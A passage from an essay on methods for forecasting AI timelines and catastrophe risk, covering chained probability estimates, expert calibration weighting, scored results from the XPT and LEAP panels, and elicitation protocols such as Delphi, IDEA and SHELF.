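Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) took the method further in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, which they interpreted as under $25 an hour. The paper was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

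| Step by 2043, given the steps above | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
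| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to 1.1%, and accounting for five possible interruptions lowers that to 0.4%. Even if every technical problem were certain to be solved, the possible interruptions would limit the probability to 38%.

The two authors acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. In defence of their chain, they said they had kept the steps general enough to cover different routes and had estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had happened. Their treatment of regulation and war supports the second claim. They reasoned that governments would be more likely to intervene, and rivals more likely to attack, if cheap AGI was in sight. Assuming the earlier steps had happened therefore lowered some of their later probabilities, whereas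 critics of chains usually expect it to raise them.

None of the ten steps has been settled, and 16 years remain. Early evidence suggests the technical steps deserve higher probabilities. The 60% estimate for algorithms rested partly on AI's slow progress at walking and driving. Since then, Waymo, which the paper described as struggling, has extended its driverless taxi service to several American cities, and AI models now complete software tasks that take a skilled person hours.

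The 16% for running costs looks low too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years, so better software would have to provide the remaining thousandfold gain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of an earlier forecast, better algorithms have made computation about three times as effective each year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take between six and seven years. The threefold rate is for training AI systems, though, and running costs may fall at a different rate.

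We have learned less about the interruptions. No war, pandemic or depression has halted AI development since 2023. If the danger had been spread evenly over the whole period, three and a half years without an interruption would raise the combined probability of avoiding one only from 38% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected most of the danger to come later, once AGI was close, so the increase should be even smaller.

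Suppose a reader now gives 90% to algorithms, 70% to fast learning and 50% to running costs, uses 45% for the interruptions and leaves the rest unchanged. The product is still only about 4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would see this as evidence that their conclusion is robust. But the 60% for robots is supposed to be conditional on already having AI engineers who learn faster than people and work for $25 an hour. Robotics companies could then hire as many engineers as they could pay for, so 60% seems cautious.

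One commenter gave 100% to both fast learning and running costs, and those two changes alone raise the total from 0.4% to about 6%. Sanders answered that 100% was overconfident, since learning some things faster than humans doesn't show that AI will learn everything faster. That is a fair objection to certainty, but it doesn't establish which probability between 40% and 99% to choose, and the total depends on that choice.

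### Splitting a quantity

The experimental evidence for decomposition is strongest for estimates of quantities. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong found in 1994 that breaking a quantity into factors and multiplying them made estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. For more ordinary quantities, it often made estimates less accurate.

Decomposition works when people know the parts much better than the whole. A direct guess at how many liters of paint Brazilians buy each year could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, but most people know Brazil's population to within a factor of two and can reason about how often a household repaints and how much paint a room takes. A direct guess at the height of a door is already good, so multiplying the number of bricks by the size of a brick only adds errors.

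Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated the date of AGI by combining estimates of its parts. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation AGI would need, using the human brain among other guides, and how fast the computation available to AI companies was growing. The result was around the 2050s, which now looks late. According to a comparison in Astral Codex Ten, she and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected "effective" computation, which includes gains from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and on the price of chips, but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. That input, which Cotra said she had researched least, accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in growth.

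Dividing the forecast into parts did not prevent the error in the growth rate, which compounds every year, but it let other people find and fix the mistake. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version of the model, the date moved to 2030. Many people in the field now expect a similar date, but this will count as a success for the method only if AGI arrives around then. Cotra's original model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the current median, so her range was also too narrow.

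### Splitting a probability

Findings about breaking estimates of quantities into steps don't automatically apply to probabilities, because a probability can't exceed 100% and people's probability estimates depend on how an analyst divides up the possibilities.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people give an event a higher total probability when its parts are listed separately. In one of their experiments, people put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Naming a cause reminds people of it and makes it seem more likely, an effect psychologists call unpacking.

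An analyst can raise an estimate of AI risk by listing ways a catastrophe could happen, such as engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, accidental war and loss of control, or lower it by listing steps that all have to happen. Kaufman's cryonics estimate shows both effects. He listed many things that had to go right, and in his first version the entries for failing for "other" reasons added up to 75%. He cut them after discussing what the list had missed.

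Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a related effect in 2005. When people divide 100% among listed options, their answers lean toward equal shares, as if they began by treating the options as equally likely and then adjusted too little. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even experts in decision analysis showed some.

A pull toward giving each option an equal share may help explain why respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave an average of about 17% when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, but only 9% when they divided 100% among five outcomes. The pull would be toward 50% on a yes-or-no question and toward 20% with five outcomes. If every answer were a weighted average, with 27% of the weight on the equal share and 73% on the respondent's real belief, a real belief of 5% would produce both averages. This is only an illustration, because a model with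 two unknowns can nearly always fit two numbers. The two questions also differed in wording, which may explain some of the gap.

Every step in Carlsmith's chain is a yes-or-no question, so the drift toward equal shares gives some experimental support to Yudkowsky's complaint about avoiding extreme probabilities. The effect on the total depends on what the person believes. Suppose everyone moves a quarter of the way from their belief toward 50%:

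| Belief about each of six steps | True product | Product after the drift | Direct answer after the same drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 26% | 52% |
| 10% | 0.0001% | 0.006% | 12.5% |

For someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, the six-step chain halves the estimate, while the direct question hardly changes it. For someone who thinks it is extremely unlikely, the chain overstates the risk 64-fold and the direct question overstates it 125,000-fold. The chain's error is therefore much smaller when the event really is rare. But using this to choose a method for AI requires first deciding whether AI catastrophe is rare, which the survey was supposed to find out.

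None of these experiments tested whether a chain of steps makes forecasts of rare events more accurate. Researchers could test this with events whose frequency is known, such as a commercial flight diverting because of a medical emergency. One group would estimate the probability of the event directly, and another would estimate the probability of each step leading to it.

### Trees with more than one branch

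A chain follows a single path and leaves out what happens if a step fails. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, developed at the Forecasting Research Institute, that follows both branches. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that would change that probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened.

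Suppose an expert puts extinction at 17%, the expert group's average. She thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems will seriously restrict people's rights in some country by 2030, and says this would raise her estimate to 40%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen has to be about 11%, because 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 11.25% = 17%. If she says she would stay at 17% in that case, her numbers are inconsistent and the interviewer can ask her which one to change. The tree also deals with the complaint about missing routes to extinction, since the 11% includes every way extinction could happen without that event.

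The interviews produced 75 questions with clear yes-or-no criteria. One is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million to disable or destroy an AI that has been seeking power, for instance by taking over financial accounts or copying itself. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their extinction forecast. An event is informative on this measure if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot, so even a shocking event scores low if it almost certainly won't happen.

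McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' questions. But the best question, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and governments respond badly, offered only about 6% of the maximum possible information. The superforecasters expected even such a disaster to resolve little of their uncertainty about extinction.

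These scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, and people may be wrong about that. The eight forecasters were either experts who were very worried about AI or superforecasters who were not, and they made difficult conditional judgments quickly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that future research could check, once questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. That would test the hardest part of any chain, which is imagining how a step would change one's mind before it happens, but it would not show whether the original 17% was right.

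Engineers have long used larger structures of this kind. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree starts from one failure and works forward. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and examines what it would take to do the same for AI. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error, so a list of their failures is much more likely to be incomplete. Experiments on fault trees suggest that people would not notice the omissions. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein removed whole branches from a diagram of reasons why a car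 might not start, and people moved far too little of the missing probability to "all other problems".

Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks as a way to handle steps that depend on one another. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. Analysts can update it when new evidence arrives, such as the result of a safety test. Some simpler models treat the steps as independent, which is the mistake in the example of the two worlds. Jackson and colleagues say one of the main obstacles to using networks is that it is hard to get well-calibrated probabilities from experts.

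Much of that difficulty comes from the number of judgments. Carlsmith needed six probabilities because he followed one path. A full tree of six yes-or-no events, each of which may depend on all the earlier ones, needs 63. Analysts can reduce the number by leaving out weak connections, but they need experts to say which connections are weak. Many of the 63 would apply to odd situations, such as a world where nobody had much reason to build powerful AI but it caused a trillion dollars of damage anyway. Few experts will have thought about that world before the interview.

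## Can experts be scored now, and does that show whom to trust about the long run?

However analysts divide up the question, they usually get different numbers from different experts and have to decide how much to trust each one. The natural approach is to look at who has been right before. Nobody has a record on AI catastrophe, but researchers can ask the same experts other questions whose answers are known or soon will be.

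### Seed questions and Cooke's weights

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of this kind, the Classical Model. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how it works. Each expert answers the study's main questions plus a set of seed questions whose answers the researchers know or will soon know. For every question, the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle estimate, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.

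The best seed questions are forecasts in the expert's own field that resolve soon after the interview. For example, if the study concerns vaccination rates in 2030, researchers can ask in November about figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. Otherwise, they use existing figures that the experts haven't seen. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, in exactly the same format as the main ones.

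The model gives each expert two scores. The calibration score starts from where the truth fell. An expert's three values create four zones, and over many questions the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If s is the share of M questions in which the truth fell in a given zone, and p is the share expected, the total gap is

D = 2M × (sum over the four zones of s × ln(s/p))

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least this large by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

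The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It is the sum over the four zones of p × ln(p/r), where p is the zone's probability and r is its share of all plausible values. An expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 when asked for a percentage scores zero, because those answers spread the probability evenly from 0 to 100. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, and analysts usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff such as 0.05.

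Suppose three AI researchers forecast ten benchmark results, each a percentage, and that each researcher's ranges always look like the one in the table:

| | Truth in each zone | Calibration | Low, middle, high | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 20, 50, 80 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 35, 50, 65 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Chloe | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 45, 50, 55 | 1.76 | 0.003 |

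Chloe's ranges are very narrow and missed the true value six times out of ten, so the cutoff removes her. Ben gets a little over 60% of the weight and Ana gets the rest. The combined forecast is the weighted average of their two probability distributions.

The difference between calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.39 means little. In Hanea and Nane's example, two experts with identical ranges get those scores. The second scores lower only because four of their middle estimates were exactly right, and the model counts a true value equal to the middle estimate as falling below it. Hanea and Nane therefore advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good. That is a lenient standard with ten questions. By my calculation, an expert whose 90% ranges missed four times, twice on each side, would still score 0.10 if the other six answers split evenly above and below the middle estimates.

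In a collection of studies from before 2006, 73% of 322 experts failed, scoring below 0.05. They were specialists answering questions close to their own work, so AI researchers probably wouldn't do much better.

### Do the weights help?

According to Hanea and Nane, giving every expert the same weight often works about as well as weighting experts by performance when the aim is a single best estimate, but performance weights do better when the aim is to describe the uncertainty.

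The fairest test computes the weights from some of the seed questions and checks the result on the others. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 with 33 studies, using 80% of the seed questions each time to set the weights. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that multiplies calibration by information. They scored higher because their forecasts were more informative, although the equal-weight forecasts were somewhat better calibrated on the held-out questions. Which method is better therefore depends on how much the user minds a range that is too narrow. Robert Clemen had argued in 2008 that the advantage of performance weights on held-out questions was not at all clear.

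The method suits AI timelines better than probabilities of catastrophe because it works on quantities such as dates and prices. Cooke also proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but few people have used it, and Hanea and Nane say it needs many more seed questions. They also see no reason to think that skill at one type of task carries over to another. In a couple of studies, the experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other, which is the judgment that a tree of events requires.

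The calibration score also assumes that the answers to the seed questions are independent, but those about AI milestones are not. An expert whose 90% ranges contained the truth nine times in ten, but whose middle estimate was too low every time, would score about 0.003 and lose all weight. One year of fast AI progress could do this to nearly everyone on a panel and leave the forecast to the few who always guess high. When every expert is badly calibrated, Hanea and Nane think equal weights are much better.

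### The first 38 answers from the XPT

The largest set of scored forecasts from people who have also given probabilities of human extinction from AI comes from the XPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September. The questions covered AI, nuclear and biological weapons, and climate technology.

Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given in 2022 to what then happened:

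| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results depended on the same improvements in language models, so they were not independent. If they are counted as a single piece of evidence of average strength, an observer who had trusted the two groups equally beforehand should now favor the experts by about 3 to 1 on questions of this kind. If the results had been independent, the odds would be about 65 to 1.

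The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, and on AI this made them less wrong.

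Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Still, the typical forecaster failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. This is a good reason to publish a panel's median and pay little attention to any one member.

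The institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change scores well on such questions as long as nothing dramatic happens. The same rule would put the probability of human extinction at zero, and that forecast would score perfectly until extinction happened.

The organizers compared each person's accuracy with that person's estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the people who had forecast best up to 2025 were about as worried about 2100 as the rest.

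The finding rules out a strong relationship, but the study could have missed a weak one. With at most 169 participants, a correlation smaller than about 0.15 is hard to tell from zero. Thirty-eight questions on several subjects also give only a rough measure of skill, which pulls any real correlation toward zero. Few of the questions had much to do with extinction.

### Scores for 2025 and 2026

More AI forecasts have resolved since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored the 2025 forecasts of 421 online survey respondents, most of them recruited through social media and a newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would have extremely bad results. They were far more worried than ESPAI's respondents, 38% of whom gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

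| Question for the end of 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
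| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on the benchmarks, except for Cybench. It was too low by nearly half on revenue, and it overestimated public concern by a factor of three.

The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier score for those answers is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, although the same group had done well on the benchmark questions. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but they were the only part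 of the survey that came close to catastrophic risk.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Epoch AI's explanation, which I think is a good one, is that some people have late timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do in practice, and they can still forecast benchmarks well. The 2025 scores don't test whether they are right about that, which is what divides the two groups.

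LEAP's forecasts were further off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and that only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. AI reached 94% in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most.

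Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the top quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming. Todd reports that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

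Some forecasters overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. Actual progress has therefore fallen between the predictions of the best-known aggressive scenario and those of the expert panels. Todd considers the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

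If experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI progress several years in a row, the AGI dates they gave in that period are probably too late as well. This inference is weaker for anyone who thinks the remaining obstacles are things benchmarks don't measure. The underestimates also provide almost no evidence about whether AGI would be dangerous.

### A proof ahead of schedule

In August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous problems that were unsolved in 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them and offered $1 million for each. The median expert gave 10%, 20% and 60%, and the other two groups gave similar numbers.

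On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and one of the seven problems. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The next day, it was endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the software and the mathematical library for such proofs (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

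Whether LEAP's question has resolved depends on its terms. Murphy and colleagues print them in full, and they have two parts:

- The Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI.
- For help to count as substantial, most of a panel of five specialists must agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

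If no such report exists by the deadline, the answer is no.

The first part looks nearly settled. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute says the announcement of a formally verified proof has "enormous historic significance". The institute also stresses that mathematicians still have to understand the proof and that it will not rush its evaluation for the prize, but LEAP's question requires neither human understanding nor an award. The panel of five still has to vote, and Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. With more than a year left before the first deadline, a "yes" for all three dates seems very likely.

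If so, the median expert's squared gaps will be 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. One surprise can't show that 10% was a bad forecast, but it can help compare experts who gave different forecasts. A tenth of them gave about 45% or more for 2027, and a quarter gave 3% or less. Someone who had equally trusted an expert who said 45% and one who said 3% should now trust the first about 15 times as much on questions like this one.

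Even that comparison is imperfect, because many of the people who gave low numbers were forecasting when the prize would be awarded. They pointed out that the rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and that the only award so far took more than seven. They may have been no more doubtful about the mathematics than anyone else. Others were plainly wrong about AI. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current systems seemed unable to do creative work of this kind.

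AI researchers in general were even further off. Todd reports that in the 2024 round of ESPAI, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this sort in about 2054. Todd himself had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

### How many questions it takes to check a small probability

Nearly all of these scored questions had stated probabilities of several percent or more, while the dispute over extinction is largely about whether the risk is 3%, 0.4% or lower. Checking the accuracy of probabilities that small takes a very long record of scored forecasts.

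Suppose an expert gives 1% to each of many unrelated events, and a researcher suspects that such events really happen 3% of the time. The researcher wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an expert whose 1% is correct, and an 80% chance of catching one whose events happen 3% of the time. With p₀ for the stated rate and p₁ for the suspected one, the standard formula for the number of questions is

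n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. For 1% and 3%, the top of the fraction is 0.164 + 0.144, or about 0.307, and the bottom is 0.02, so n is about 236, or roughly 240 questions. Over 240 questions, an expert who says 1% would see two or three events happen if that is correct, and about seven if the true rate is 3%. The formula is an approximation, and an exact count gives about 260 questions.

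| Stated rate | True rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 20 |
| 1% | 3% | about 240 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 2,400 |
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | about 2.4 million |

The number of questions needed to tell two rates apart rises about tenfold each time both rates fall by a factor of ten. The XPT had 172 questions, too few to distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 3% even if every question had been about a rare event and had already resolved. Recruiting more forecasters would not help, because they would be predicting the same events.

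All of this assumes that the events are independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.05, 240 questions carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that above 20. Outcomes of questions about AI are surely more strongly correlated than that. A researcher could do better with rare events from many unrelated fields, such as earthquakes, coups and bridge collapses, but that would measure how well people estimate small probabilities in general.

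In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply to Nassim Taleb and other critics who had accused the superforecasting program of pretending to measure extreme risks. They answer that the program never set out to do that and that its question writers deliberately avoided very unlikely events. They concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect its methods to help less as events become rarer, and they say that nobody has tested where the benefit runs out.

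They also fairly present their critics' objection that it might take centuries to find out which forecasters are well calibrated on such events, and that even then we would have only one run of history to go on. They answer that governments must decide which dangers to prepare for anyway, and that those decisions rest on probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. I find this a convincing reason to keep asking for the numbers, but it doesn't help us choose between an expert who says 3% and one who says 0.4%.

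### What can resolve in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The institute hopes to learn from it whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight, and whether the best medium-term forecasters hold different views on extinction. Whether accuracy lasts matters for weighting experts by their scores, because if it fades between three years and eight, there is little reason to expect it to last until 2100.

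Several questions concern effects of AI beyond benchmark scores, such as labor force participation in rich countries and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. These are closer to what people with early and late timelines disagree about. Others cover the use of nuclear weapons and the number of international health emergencies that kill at least 10,000 people. Both groups expected about two such emergencies.

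On one question, experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, an observer who had trusted the two groups equally should trust the experts nine times as much as the superforecasters on AI timelines. If he doesn't, the observer should favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome much more likely.

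The tournament's questions about extinction by 2030 will change opinion even less. Both groups thought AI was so unlikely to cause extinction by then that, if humanity survives, the superforecasters will gain an advantage of only about one part in 5,000.

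## What does a full elicitation session look like, and how have AI risk studies run theirs?

Few forecasts relevant to catastrophe will resolve before 2030, so for now researchers can improve how they question experts more than how they score them. Food-safety agencies, ecologists and drug companies have worked on this for decades, since they often need numbers that nobody has measured. Many of them follow a written protocol that sets out what each expert answers alone, what the group discusses and how the answers are combined into one estimate. Delphi, IDEA and SHELF are three of the best-known protocols.

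AI has no agreed equivalent. The EU's Code of Practice for the most advanced AI models calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what it would be.

### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to stop senior or loud people from dominating a panel. Experts answer a questionnaire in private. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts answer again. After two or more rounds, the coordinator usually reports the median. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, who can then back down without embarrassment.

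In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi panels. The panels were more accurate than a simple average of independent answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five of eight studies. But agreement by itself is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who see a median tend to move toward it whether or not it is right.

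### IDEA

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains that IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion to Delphi. Experts first research the questions and answer alone. They then see everyone's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to clear up ambiguous wording and bring out evidence but does not push for agreement. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these mathematically. The facilitator holds back background data until the discussion because experts tend to anchor on any number they see first.

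In IDEA, an expert estimating a quantity gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Giving the extremes first makes experts think about how each could happen before they settle on a best guess. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst then widens or narrows their ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert gives a range of 2030 to 2050 for an AI milestone, with a best guess of 2036 and 70% confidence. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of 2036 by 90/70, which gives roughly 2028 to 2054.

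For the probability of a single event, the protocol leaves out the fourth question, since few people can say how confident they are in a degree of confidence. Experts give only their lowest plausible probability, their highest and their best guess.

The team also tested the protocol on questions whose answers could be measured within months. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and second-round estimates improved on first-round ones. People could improve by learning what a question meant or hearing about data they had missed, but both kinds of help are harder to give someone forecasting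 human extinction.

### SHELF

Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan designed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, for decisions that need a single probability distribution. The MATCH *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool*, a free website that builds on SHELF's software, covers the stage where experts give their judgments individually. In its "roulette" method, the expert places chips in bins of possible values. With 20 chips, each represents a 5% probability. In the "quartile" method, the expert first names the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, then splits each half in the same way. The software fits a smooth curve and shows what the curve implies, so the expert can object.

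In the group stage, the experts see each other's curves and discuss them. The facilitator then asks what a rational, impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would believe, and the group agrees on one curve. This avoids an average that none of the experts believes, but some people may dominate the discussion, a risk that Delphi removes. Hanea and Nane warn about dominating and uncooperative personalities in workshops, and about people deferring to a colleague's reputation. In a 2021 study for a clinical trial, SHELF's group curve scored better than either equal weights or Cooke's weights, and all three beat the individual experts. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single panel.

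SHELF would need changes for AI timelines. In the procedure on its website, the expert gives lower and upper limits that they are certain will contain the answer, so they cannot allow for the possibility that a milestone never happens. An interviewer would have to ask separately whether it ever will.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT survey of 272 experts, is the largest AI risk study to follow one of these protocols closely. It ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. The list had 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and experts rated severity only for risks in their own areas. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective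 precautions. The survey counted a million deaths as a catastrophe. In later rounds, experts saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers.

Of the 272, 214 finished all three rounds. On average, they put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with precautions. Even with precautions, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

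That floor may come partly from people's usual tendency to divide points equally, which here means giving 20 to each level. An expert who believed that toxic content had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but moved a quarter of the way toward 20%, would write almost 6%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers.

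The headline figures are final answers, so they don't show how far the panel moved between rounds. The experts' comments show that some changed their minds. One raised a rating for schools and universities from "minimally vulnerable" to "highly vulnerable" after reading what others had written. Another wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The team has published its data, so others may be able to measure the movement.

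After three rounds of written comments, experts still disagreed about what "AI welfare and rights" meant. Some rated the risk of harm to AI systems and others the risk of harm to people, and Saeri and colleagues left the ratings out of their charts. An IDEA facilitator would probably have caught this in the first discussion. The experts also saw AI-generated summaries displayed above one another's comments, so a slanted summary could have swayed the whole group.

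### Sending contradictions back

A facilitator can also look for contradictions within one person's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this systematically in its 2026 study of economists' AI forecasts. Participants forecast economic growth overall, and also assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. Since one of the three scenarios has to happen, someone who expects growth of 2%, 2.5% and 4% in them contradicts themselves by forecasting 5% overall.

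The team ran seven such checks and emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers failed one. It told them they could leave their answers unchanged if they meant them, and offered an extra $50 to those who spent substantial time on the review. Afterward the team deleted only the forecasts whose overall figure was still outside the range of the scenario figures.

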